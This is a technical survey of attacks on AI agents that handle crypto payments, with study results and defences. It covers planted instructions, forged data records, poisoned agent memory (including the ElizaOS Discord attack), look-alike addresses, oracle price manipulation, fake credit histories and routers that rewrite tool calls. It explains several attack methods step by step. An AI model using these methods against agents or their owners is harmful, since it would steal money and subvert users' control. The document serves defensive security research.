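Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,054 cases in which attackers succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent running GPT-4. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, against 935 planted instructions in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. The attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, with no defence beyond the model's own training. The two benchmarks use different attacks and tasks, so the ratio between their results doesn't measure progress, but test design alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

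Fewer tests give the agent a way to pay. CrAIBench, a 2025 benchmark, has more than 500 attack cases on blockchain tasks, but it predates the current models. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent with a browser and payment tools, set no spending limit, and sent it to the fake library site in a sandbox. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler gives one outcome per model, and a model that declined once might pay on another attempt, so 4 in 26 is not an attack success rate. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports 20 trials of a test wallet run by Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Haiku. Most planted instructions also failed there, but both models proposed a deposit into a fake bridge (bridges move assets between blockchains).

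A low rate does not make an agent safe if attempts are cheap. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an attacker needs only one success, and recommends measuring the probability p that a given attack works. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.002, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 500 attempts and 95% after 1,500. Sending a small transfer on Base costs roughly 0.12 cents, so 1,500 transfers with planted text would cost less than two dollars. In practice, repeated attempts on one agent are not independent, because a sentence that fails to influence a model once will probably fail again. An attacker would have to vary the wording or spread the attempts over many agents.

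Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media, for *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, that the scammers may have chosen amounts of $1 to $5 to stay within agents' usual spending limits. Whatever their motive, a limit on single payments would let a $3 payment through.

### Data injection

Choi and colleagues studied data injection, in which an attacker writes content that the model mistakes for a record it already has reason to trust, such as the sender of an email or the result of an earlier tool call. The attack contains no instruction to the agent, which continues with its owner's task but relies on a forged fact.

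For example, suppose an owner tells an agent to pay only invoices emailed by a certain supplier. An attacker sends an email from an unrelated address, and its body imitates the end of one email record and the start of another that names the supplier as the sender. The email software correctly passes this on as one message from the attacker, but the model may interpret it as two, the second apparently from the supplier.

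The difference from planted instructions can be written formally. Let M be the model, I the instructions, T the trusted data (such as the sender field), U the untrusted data (such as the email's body) and A the attacker's text. The symbol ‖ means that one text contains another. In both attacks, the attacker can write only in U.

Instruction injection: M(I, T, U‖A) ≈ M(I‖A, T, U)

Data injection: M(I, T, U‖A) ≈ M(I, T‖A, U)

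The model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions in the first case and part of the trusted data in the second. A defence that keeps U out of I does not necessarily keep it out of T.

The forgery depends on delimiters, the characters that separate one record or field from the next. In JSON, a common format for tool results, these include quotation marks and curly brackets. A well-written tool adds a backslash to any quotation mark inside an email so that it can't end the field. But language models read delimiters less strictly than ordinary software does. When Choi and colleagues replaced the quotation marks in the forged text with dollar signs, which are not valid JSON delimiters, the attack still succeeded in 38.8% of attempts against GPT-5.2, compared with 41.8% for quotation marks with backslashes.

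Their first experiment used 157 cases and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in the second half of 2025. Each model received a simple question, such as who had sent an email or how many events were in a calendar, and a tool result containing a forgery. The models gave the forged answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on JSON data, and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on descriptions of web pages. Complete fake records worked better than stray fake fields, which succeeded 11.8% to 20.0% of the time.

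For the second experiment, Choi and colleagues added 108 data injection attacks to the simulated tasks used in the test of planted instructions. Of these attacks, 49.1% succeeded against the GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted almost all the planted instructions. Only nine of the 108 attacks were in the banking simulation, so the result is weak evidence about payments. Newer models may also do better, but training a model to ignore instructions in its data would not by itself solve this problem.

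Choi and colleagues also tricked commercial products. In one case, they posted a product review with a fake "Read More" button that had the same reference number as the page's real "Buy Now" button. Three browsing agents, including Claude in Chrome, clicked "Buy Now" when they tried to read more reviews. Claude in Chrome first asked the user for confirmation, but didn't identify the button it would click. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it gives page elements random references that an attacker can't predict.

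The attacker has to know the format of the agent's data, which is easy to learn when the agent or tool is open source, as many blockchain agents are. A payment record also puts a memo written by a stranger next to an amount and a sender that the ledger guarantees. The experiments did not use blockchain data, but a forged second payment in a memo would have the same structure as the forged email.

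### Look-alike addresses

Some misleading inputs need no forged formatting because they contain only genuine records. *SPA* notes that an agent can follow its owner's plan exactly and still send money to an account an attacker chose.

Address poisoning is the blockchain version. An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal characters after its prefix, and many wallets display only the first and last few. An attacker who sees a company pay the same supplier every month generates new addresses until one matches the supplier's in, say, the first four and last four characters. This takes 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, attempts on average, or around seven minutes at ten million addresses a second. The attacker then sends the company a tiny payment from the new address. With many tokens, the attacker can even record a transfer of zero tokens from the company to the new address, because a zero-token transfer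 doesn't require the company's permission.

The company's history now contains both addresses. An agent told to pay the usual supplier may copy the wrong one, and no filter will find anything suspicious because the transfers are all valid. A saved address book solves most of the problem because ordinary code can compare all 40 characters of an address with the saved one, but it doesn't help with the first payment to a new supplier.

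Zscaler's second live case also shows the value of a trusted reference. A site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking crypto portfolios, contained hidden text labeling it as the official address. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the real DeBank site was also in the context.

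### A correct decision from a false price

An oracle can give an agent a false price even when its software works perfectly, because an attacker can change the market that the oracle measures. Suppose a lending agent may lend up to half the value of a borrower's collateral, and a borrower offers 100,000 units of a rarely traded token. The agent's oracle takes the token's price from a single trading pool that holds 100,000 tokens and 100,000 USDC. The pool keeps the product of the two balances constant, and the price is the USDC balance divided by the token balance. Before offering the collateral, the borrower buys 50,000 tokens from the pool for 100,000 USDC.

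| | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the pool | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| USDC in the pool | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Product of the balances | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Price of one token | $1 | $4 |
| Value of the collateral | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Largest loan allowed | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The agent reads a price of $4, values the collateral at $400,000, applies the 50% limit and lends 200,000 USDC. It has calculated correctly and followed its owner's rule. The borrower then sells the 50,000 tokens back to the pool, gets back the 100,000 USDC minus trading fees, and never repays the loan. The agent still holds the collateral, which is worth $100,000 at the original price. If it sells all the collateral into the same pool, it receives only 50,000 USDC and loses $150,000.

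Lending contracts face the same attack, but there the borrower can raise the price, take the loan and sell the tokens back within one transaction, before anyone else can trade. An AI agent takes seconds to decide, so the false price has to last longer, and other traders may push it back down by selling. If the price in this example returned to $1 before the borrower sold, the borrower would lose $50,000 on the 50,000 extra tokens but still make about $50,000 overall by not repaying the loan.

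One remedy is to average the price over time. If the false price lasts 12 seconds, a 30-minute average rises only to $1.02. But the average also responds slowly to a real crash. Fifteen minutes after a token has lost half its value, the average is still three quarters of the old price, so the agent lends too much. Comparing prices across several markets helps if the token trades actively in more than one. A language model might also detect that a price has quadrupled in a minute and refuse the loan, but only if its context includes the recent prices.

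### Invented credit histories

When a loan lacks enough collateral, the lender depends on the borrower's record. A borrower can manufacture a record on a blockchain through wash trades, in which the same person is on both sides. For example, a borrower with two wallets can "sell" a service from one to the other, send the money back, and repeat this until the first wallet appears to belong to a busy merchant. The records are accurate in that every transfer took place.

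The fees Ling and colleagues found for x402 payments work out at about 0.26 cents each, so 1,000 sham sales would cost $2.60 in fees. The self-payments and closed loops they found show that such patterns are common, although the motive may not have been to obtain credit.

A Sybil attacker, who controls many identities, can multiply the gain. Suppose a lender offers $5,000 without collateral to any wallet that has repaid nine loans of $100 at 2% interest. The attacker pays $18 in interest to qualify each wallet. With 100 wallets, the attacker pays $1,800 in interest, borrows $500,000 and never repays it. An agent that assesses each wallet separately would treat them as 100 reliable borrowers. Mao and colleagues describe false identities and wash trading as threats to agent markets, but list only one work as direct support for that route, so its importance in agent lending is still uncertain.

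A lender can look for wallets with a common source of funds, as Ling and colleagues did, but honest customers of one exchange can also share a source. Checking each borrower's legal identity is more reliable but removes the anonymity that attracts some borrowers to blockchain lending.

### Delimiters, filters and training

Developers have tried three main ways of making the model itself harder to mislead. The simplest is to mark outside data clearly. Spotlighting places special markers around or throughout untrusted text, while StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of a structured prompt. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) credits spotlighting with improving the separation of sources, but treats both techniques as partial defences. It also cites work on adversarial suffixes, strings of characters that override a model's safeguards, as evidence that rules written only in the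 prompt are brittle.

A warning in the prompt is an even weaker defense. Schefold told models to ignore any instructions embedded in the contract code and found no overall benefit. Some models did better with the warning and others did worse.

Delimiters that the attacker cannot predict work better. When Choi and colleagues added a random suffix to every field name, the success rate of data injection in JSON fell to at most 3.0% in the simple question test, from between 31.3% and 43.3%. In the full agent test, it fell only from 49.1% to 28.7%. Many of the remaining attacks added a fake item to a list, such as an extra transaction in an account history, and the agent included it in the total without checking its field names. Removing all delimiter-like characters from outside text also stopped most attacks, but it lowered the models' accuracy on harmless JSON questions from over 80% to around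 70%, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters.

Filters are separate models that look for attacks. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which scans text before the agent reads it, caught 326 of the 935 planted instructions in the same study and none of the 108 data injections. It had learned to recognise commands, and the data injections contained none. AlignmentCheck examines the agent's proposed actions. It allowed 94 of the 108 data injections and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason in only one case. It checks whether an action matches the owner's request, and an action based on a forged fact still matches.

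Training has the best record against planted instructions. Developers teach a model to prioritize text from the owner and developer over text from tools, which is called an instruction hierarchy. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* cautions that such training reduces the risk but does not remove it, and that researchers tested it mainly on models outside working agents. GPT-5.2's 0.2% rate is newer evidence from an agent and is hard to explain without such training. The same model's 49.1% rate for data injection shows the limit of this training, which does not teach the model which parts of the data to trust.

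In Choi and colleagues' test, controls outside the model worked better against forged facts, but the strictest one made the agent much less useful.

| Defence around GPT-5.2 | Data injections that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules on which actions and values to allow (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where each value came from (CaMeL) | 0% | 36.5% |

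CaMeL uses one model to choose actions and a second, with no access to tools, to read untrusted text. That separation alone let 25.0% of the attacks through, because the second model extracted forged values and passed them on. The strict version labels each value with its source and blocks actions that depend on untrusted values. It stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. A payment agent with a few fixed tasks might complete a larger share of them, since its owner can specify in advance which sources may supply a recipient or an amount. The lending agent in the example above would still have made the same loan, because its false price came from an oracle its owner had approved.

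## Corrupting an agent's stored memory

Text planted in a web page can mislead an agent only while the page is in its context, unless the agent saves the text to memory. The agent's software may then retrieve it days later, during another task or for another user, and by then it looks like part of the agent's own history.

### How agents save and retrieve memories

A language model can use information from an earlier session only if software puts it back into the context. Including every past conversation would be slow and expensive, and would eventually exceed the model's context limit. Developers therefore give agents a memory store, which is a database or set of files that holds the owner's preferences, facts about suppliers or markets, and records of earlier tasks.

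*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes agent memory as a cycle of two operations. Before session t, a function ρ retrieves stored text relevant to the user's request xₜ. After the session, a function U updates the memory store M with τₜ, a record of the session.

retrieved text = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Many systems retrieve the few stored texts closest in meaning to the new request. To compare them, they convert each text and the request into lists of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers. They will therefore tend to retrieve a false record about paying a supplier when the owner asks to pay that supplier. Other systems don't search. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, copies its stored memory into its standing instructions at the start of every session.

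Text can reach the store in four ways, according to Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*:

- Something in the context tells the agent to remember it.
- Standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems useful.
- The software summarises a long conversation to save space, and stores the summary.
- The agent turns a finished task into a procedure for next time.

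Only the first requires the attacker to use a command. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, so a plausible false statement may be enough.

### Direct and indirect memory injection

In direct memory injection, the attacker has write access to the store, perhaps through a stolen password, a badly configured cloud database or another agent that shares the same memory. In indirect memory injection, the attacker only gives the agent something to read and relies on the agent to save it. Using the earlier notation, where h is the history, ⊕ means insertion and δ is the false record, the context under a direct attack is

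c* = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ ⊕ δ)

An indirect attack produces a similar context, but the attacker inserts δ through the prompt p or the outside data d in an earlier session, and the agent's own software saves it to h.

Patlan and colleagues demonstrated a direct attack in the first version of their study. They edited the database of an agent for Cosmos, a family of blockchains, adding an instruction to replace the recipient of all future transfers. When a user requested an ordinary transfer on a test network, the agent sent the tokens to the attacker's address. Most other research concerns indirect attacks, which need far less access.

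### The ElizaOS study

Researchers at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation mainly targeted ElizaOS in the study. This framework kept the conversations of all users on all platforms in one database and fed recent ones back to the model. Shared history allows an agent that serves a community to remind members of earlier decisions. It also lets anyone who can talk to the agent write text that will be in the context when someone else asks for a payment.

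Patlan and colleagues began with a plain prompt injection. They connected an agent to an X account and to a wallet on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network whose currency has no market value. A reply to the agent on X asked it to send 0.001 ether to "my other account", and it did. A similar request worked on Ethereum's main network, where the agent sent real money.

The researchers then put tags around all text from X and told the model to treat anything inside the tags as data. This stopped the attack except when the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. In that case, the agent still carried out a stranger's request on X, because the genuine transfer was in the shared history and made the new request look normal.

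For the memory attack, the researchers posted a message on the chat platform Discord that imitated the format of ElizaOS's own log. It contained invented entries in which an administrator ordered the agent to send all transfers to one address, the agent agreed, and the agent then made a transfer as ordered. The last line was a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered it, and ElizaOS saved the whole message.

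On March 4, 2025, a user on X asked the agent to send 0.001 ether to a different address, but the agent sent it to the address from the Discord message instead. Its reply on X included the wrong address, so an attentive user could have noticed the error, but the agent did not wait for an answer.

| Attack | Network | Real money |
|---|---|---|
| Request in a reply on X | Sepolia (test) | No |
| Similar request in a reply on X | Ethereum main network | Yes |
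| False record planted through Discord, transfer requested on X | Sepolia (test) | No |
| Instruction written into the database | Cosmos test network | No |

The two memory attacks showed that the method worked in software people were using at the time, but neither moved real money.

### CrAIBench

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated blockchain tasks, to measure how often such attacks succeed. It has 135 multi-step tasks with 564 injections and 31 single-step tasks with 121 injections, for a total of 166 tasks and 685 injections. In a typical multi-step task, the agent has to look up how much ether its owner last staked (locked up to earn rewards) and withdraw the same amount. Other tasks involve trading, votes and NFTs.

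The benchmark records three results by comparing the simulated accounts before and after each run:

- how often the agent completes its task when there is no attack
- how often it completes the task under attack without doing anything the attacker wanted
- how often it does what the attacker wanted, which is the attack success rate

The researchers ran the multi-step tasks on four models with three system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes. The default prompt did not specifically warn about attacks, the secure prompt warned about risky content in memory and tool results, and the confirmation prompt told the agent to ask the user before any transaction. All three runs also marked retrieved text as data. The rates below pool the three prompts and are calculated from the detailed results.

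| Model | Prompt injection | Memory injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 34% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.4% | 55.1% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models, ignored almost every instruction planted in a tool result but followed 55.1% of the false memories. That figure is an average over very different conditions.

| System prompt for Sonnet 3.7 | Prompt injection | Memory injection | Harmless tasks completed |
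|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.8% | 75.4% | 126 of 135 |
| Secure | 1.2% | 50.5% | 126 of 135 |
| Confirmation | 1.1% | 39.5% | 101 of 135 |

The confirmation prompt gave the most protection but also stopped useful work. GPT-4o completed 122 harmless tasks with the default prompt but only 25 with the confirmation prompt, probably because the benchmark has no user to answer the model's questions.

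Patlan and colleagues attribute the gap between the two attacks to trust, since a false memory looks like an instruction the agent has already accepted. The layout of the test may also have contributed. In their published sample run, the false memory was in a user message, whereas the planted instructions were in tool results, which models learn to trust less. A developer could reduce the false memory's advantage by presenting memories as tool results.

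The benchmark also starts with the false memory already in the context, so the 55.1% figure leaves out attacks that fail because the agent never saves the text or never retrieves it.

### A model trained to resist false memories

Patlan and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to address this problem. They trained it on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories attached and 3,000 ordinary requests. Each example included a short chain of reasoning, written by GPT-4o, that led to the correct action.

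| Version of the model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 44.6% | 83.9% |
| Original with a security prompt | 55.4% | 19.0% | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 1.7% | 85.1% | 87.1% |

The reasoning mattered, because a version trained without it still failed in about 8.3% of attacks.

This is a large improvement, but the test used only the 31 single-step tasks and their 121 injections. The 1.7% represents two successful attacks, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The researchers did not report results for the fine-tuned model on the 564 multi-step injections, where the agent has more chances to go wrong. They also did not let an attacker study the trained model and adapt.

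They also did not report a test in which the model needed a genuine memory to do its job. A model that had learned to ignore its memory completely would have done well in the test they did report, but would be a poor assistant.

### Newer models

The models tested in CrAIBench are all from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are outdated. Tests from 2026 show that newer models still act on false memories and that the design of the memory system has a large effect.

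Yang and colleagues ran agents through sequences of 3 to 60 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They planted one piece of text in a tool result, usually during the first task, and did not intervene again. In the banking tasks, the text was meant to make the agent send $10 to an attacker's account. The table shows how often an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna carried out the attacker's goal in later tasks, in sequences that stayed within one of the four areas. For the last column, another model had rewritten the text to suit each memory system.

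| Memory system | What it keeps | Basic text | Adapted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full sessions | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | A core memory that is always in the context, plus an archive | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and their relations | 7.8% | 9.3% |

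Mem0 extracts facts from a session instead of keeping its text, and some trace of the basic text survived in only 61% of runs. Graphiti saved the text almost every time but seldom returned it. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the false instruction was stored word for word, but the search returned only facts about relations.

The closest equivalent to CrAIBench's measure is the attack's success rate once the agent has retrieved the false memory. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this was 14% to 24% for the basic text and 29% to 64% for the adapted text. The tasks and attacks differ too much from CrAIBench's for the results to measure progress since Sonnet 3.7, but the higher rates are concerning.

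A false memory has less effect when the agent has a longer history. When the agents already had about 50 unrelated conversations in memory and worked on mixed tasks, the attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of the task sequences.

Other 2026 studies delivered the false memory by email. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested 16 office scenarios on five memory systems and four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents saved about 98% of the false memories, and about 60% later influenced the agent's behaviour. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, didn't reveal it to the user and later acted on it. By that measure, a single email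 succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases on the personal agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These tests are good evidence that models newer than those in CrAIBench still had this weakness. They are only weak evidence of how often a current trading agent would lose money, because none of them used a blockchain wallet and stronger models have appeared since.

### Source labels and limits on writing

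An agent's software can label each memory with its source, such as the owner, a tool or a stranger. Ordinary code, rather than the model, has to assign the label, because a message's text can misstate its source. In the ElizaOS attack, the planted message contained invented speaker names, so a model that inferred the source from the text would have labeled it wrongly.

Text can easily lose its label when an agent summarizes it. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes how a secret from a configuration file can turn into neutral prose in a weekly summary, with nothing to show where it came from. A stranger's claim about a payment address could lose its label in the same way. To prevent this, a summary would have to inherit the label of the least trusted text it draws on.

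A system can also use labels to decide what to save. Torres and colleagues propose a filter called AM-Sentry, in which a language model scores each candidate memory from 0 to 1 on several points. In its middle setting, ordinary code combines the scores:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The agent saves a memory if its usefulness score is above 0.4 and its vulnerability score is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction in such an email gets a vulnerability score of 0.8 and the filter rejects it.

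However, a false payment address could still pass. Contact information has a type score of only 0.1, which gives a vulnerability of 0.08. If the model rates the new address as essential, usefulness is 0.6 even with no trust, and the agent saves it. AM-Sentry's strictest setting also checks whether a memory could change the agent's behaviour, which might catch the false address. A separate screen checks memories again when the agent retrieves them. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness, but they tested it on office work, not payments.

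Simply saving less also helps. Dash and colleagues compared OpenClaw with Hermes, which saves memories more freely, using the same model for both.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that planted a false memory | 34.3% | 66.7% |
| Planted memories that affected a later session | 17.4% | 64.7% |
| Plausible false facts that the agent saved | 8.3% | 64.5% |

Multiplying the first two rows suggests that about 6% of attacks worked from start to finish on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. But an agent that saves less also forgets more of what its owner wanted it to remember.

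Separate memory stores for each user would have kept the corrupted memory from carrying over from Discord to X, but would remove the shared history that communities want from ElizaOS. A compromise is to share ordinary conversation and accept payment details only from the owner's authenticated account.

Filters designed for prompt injection are a weak substitute for these controls. The best filter Dash and colleagues tested, PromptArmor, detected 84% of attacks with obvious signs such as commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Checking each message alone also misses attacks spread over many sessions. In Azarafrooz's tests, even when a model read the full log of all sessions, its detection rate fell by about half when individual messages looked harmless.

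Direct injection requires different protection, because the attacker bypasses the agent's rules for saving memories. Trusted hardware, which shields a running program from the machine's operator, can stop the operator from editing the agent's memory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that it can't help if the agent saves a false post from a source it trusts. Without further safeguards, a dishonest operator could also restart the agent from an earlier state and feed it different inputs, leaving two contradictory versions of its memory.

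### Expiry dates and clean-up

An expiry date limits how long a false memory can do harm. The studies above did not test expiry dates, but Yang and colleagues' longest sequences suggest where they would be useful. With four of the memory systems, the attack succeeded less often as more tasks went by, even though nothing expired. With Letta, it still succeeded about 15% of the time more than 30 tasks later, probably because Letta kept the false instruction in its core memory. Expiry dates would help most in a system like that.

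How long an agent should store a payment address depends on how often it pays that address. An agent that pays a supplier once a month has to store the address for more than a month, which is long enough for a false address to receive at least one payment.

An agent that obeys a false memory may copy it into a saved record of what it did, and that record then looks like a precedent. With A-MEM and the adapted text, 63% of the tasks that retrieved the false memory retrieved at least one such copy. If each copy gets a new expiry date, the false memory can persist indefinitely, so copies need to keep the original date.

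*memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, helps with clean-up after an attack by logging every write. An investigator can trace a false memory to the call that created it, then delete the memory. If the false memory has become mixed with a genuine one, the recovery tool sets it aside for a person to review. The format can also require approval before each write, but that option is off by default.

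### Checking memory against the blockchain

Blockchain agents have an advantage over office assistants because the ledger records their payments independently of their memory. Ordinary code can check a remembered payment, such as 500 USDC sent to a supplier at a certain address on November 3, against the ledger and discard the memory if the transfer doesn't exist. The safer design is to read balances and past payments from the ledger each time instead of storing them in memory. That would also help an agent that loses its records through a fault, as the agent Lobstar Wilde did.

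The ElizaOS attack used a false record that the owner wanted all future transfers to go to a new address. The ledger can't confirm such a record because it shows only that transfers happened. A check that accepts any address with earlier contact would also approve the look-alike addresses used in address poisoning.

After one successful attack, the ledger contains a real transfer to the false address, signed with the agent's key, so a check for earlier payments will approve the next payment to that address. A saved address book avoids this problem if only the owner can change it.

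## Attacks between the agent's decision and the signed transaction

An attacker can also interfere with the components around the model instead of its data and memory. Several companies may handle a payment between the owner's request and the signature, and most of their software accepts what it receives without checking who produced it.

### The control path

The control path is the chain of components that turns a decision into a signed transaction. It starts at the user interface, the app or web page where the owner types a request. A router, which forwards requests to several model providers, may sit between the agent's software and the provider. A tool server, often run by a third party, carries out the model's tool calls, and other agents may send information or orders. The last component is the signer, the part of the wallet that can use the private key.

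| Component | What it passes on | What the next component takes on trust | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | The owner's request or approval | The owner wrote or saw exactly this | Large thefts from human users |
| Model provider or router | The model's tool call | The model produced it | Routers on the market that altered tool calls |
| Tool server | Descriptions and results | The tool does what its description says | Malicious plugins, one small theft from a person |
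| Another agent | A message or an order | The sender meant it and had the authority to give it | Theft of tokens from an agent's wallet |
| Agent's software | A request to sign | The owner would want this payment | Any of the attacks above |
| Signer | A signed transaction | The person or program using the key was entitled to | Any of the attacks above |

If the signer checks only the format of a request, it signs an altered payment just like a genuine one.

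The best evidence about attacks on user interfaces comes from thefts that involved no AI agent. Attackers stole $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit after altering the code of the web page that its staff used to approve transfers. Check Point Research's *how an attacker drained 50m from a defi protocol through role escalation* describes how the page showed the signers the original details while the code changed the recipient. Customers of the betting site Polymarket lost almost $3 million after someone injected a malicious script into its web page, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket users' funds stolen, again*. Owners of AI agents set limits and approve exceptions through similar pages, so human approval protects them only if the page shows the transaction that the wallet will sign.

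### How a router can change a correct decision

Developers use routers because one account gives them access to many models, often at a lower price or in regions that a provider doesn't serve. The connections on both sides of the router are encrypted, but the router has to decrypt each message to forward it, so it can read and change the contents.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, write a model's response as

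r = (x, c)

where x is the text that a person reads and c is the part that software executes, such as a payment function with its recipient and amount. The agent executes c without any proof that the model wrote it. Suppose the model correctly decides to pay a seller one cent, and the router replaces the seller's address with its operator's. The format is still valid, so the agent's code passes the command to the wallet, which signs it. Training the model to resist planted instructions can't prevent this, because the router makes the change after the model has finished.

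The agent's log may not show the change either. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the router sent the altered response back to the same model to reword the text around the command, so the explanation matched the altered action and was in the model's usual style. An auditor reading the log would see a consistent account of a payment that the model never proposed.

Many agents can use a router. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a router, and found 25 interactive agents or similar programs. Of these, 23 let the user choose the service that handles requests. The share among all agents may be lower, because the sample includes only applications that already use a router.

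### The study of 428 routers

Some routers on the market alter commands. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 paid routers through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They examined the tool calls the routers returned and planted bait in the traffic, including Amazon Web Services credentials and the private key of an Ethereum account they owned.

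Nine routers, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code into the responses. Planted AWS credentials sent through 17 routers later showed activity, and in one case someone took ether from the researchers' account. Two routers attacked only under certain conditions. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a blog post that examines the study in detail, lists several such triggers, including the 50th request and a session in which the agent ran commands without asking a person. A buyer who tested a router with 30 requests would have missed an attack that started after 50. A router's operator could similarly leave small payments alone and wait for a large transfer.

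These counts don't show how common malicious routers are in general. *The Cost of Proxies* points out that the researchers sampled the market where they were most likely to find abuse, and one malicious router among 28 paid ones is too few to estimate a rate. The credential results are also hard to attribute, because a router may forward traffic through other routers, and any of them could have leaked the credentials or the private key. But the theft of ether shows that someone obtained a private key from this traffic and used it. An agent whose model never receives the key avoids this theft, although a router can still change the payments the agent requests.

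Liu and colleagues then tested how an apparently honest router can expose its users. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and other people used it to generate 100 million tokens of text. They also set up badly secured decoy routers, which handled 2 billion tokens. This traffic exposed 99 credentials and included 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 of them, the agent was already running commands without human approval. The owner of a decoy could have read and altered all of its traffic, even if the users had bought access from an honest seller.

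*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later tested 20 routers from a different part of the market. All of them offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, accepted credit cards or PayPal, and had English websites. The researchers confirmed no injected code in 3,332 responses to ordinary coding and setup requests. However, four routers returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. None did so when the test was repeated 11 to 18 days later. The researchers never executed the calls and could not tell whether the routers had caused them deliberately.

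The two studies are compatible because Wu and colleagues excluded sellers that accepted only cryptocurrency, and their short requests contained no wallet or credentials to steal. The disabled tool calls still matter for payments. If an owner allows an agent only to read balances, the agent's own software has to reject payment commands, because the router may drop or change a setting in the request.

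Software on the agent's side can catch some altered commands. In *The Cost of Proxies*, Liu and colleagues examined three measures. A policy gate, which blocks risky commands that break fixed rules, stopped all the sample attacks and wrongly blocked about 1% of harmless calls, but an attacker could get around it by using an approved web domain. A detector for unusual tool calls caught 89% of injected commands and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, but it did much worse against attackers who knew how it worked. A log of every response helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't stop an attack.

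### Whether signed model responses would help

The agent could reject altered commands if the model provider signed each response. Luo and colleagues built a system of this kind called sign-c. A program on the provider's side signs a short record,

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s identifies the session, t is the turn within it, q is the agent's request and c is the action. The function κ puts the request and action into a standard form, and H is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if its input changes. A small program beside the agent calculates the same record from what it sent and received, and rejects the action if the two don't match.

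Each part of the record prevents a different attack. The standard form lets a router reorder fields or change spacing without invalidating the signature, but changing a recipient or amount invalidates it. Including the session and turn prevents the router from reusing an earlier signed payment. Including the request prevents the router from changing the question and returning a genuine, signed answer to the altered version. The agent's side also has to know in advance that a provider signs its responses, or the router could remove the signature.

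Luo and colleagues tested sign-c with Claude Opus 4.6 on simulated tasks. In the banking tasks, which are the closest to payments, sign-c blocked every altered action.

| Defence | Altered banking actions that succeeded | Banking tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Delimiters around outside data | 79.9% | 75.0% |
| CaMeL | 75.8% | 56.2% |
| sign-c | 0% | 75.0% |

CaMeL, which stopped every forged fact in Choi and colleagues' test, did little here because it cannot confirm that an action came from the model. The delimiters failed for a similar reason. Signing and checking increased response time by 0.0167%, and sign-c rejected no genuine responses.

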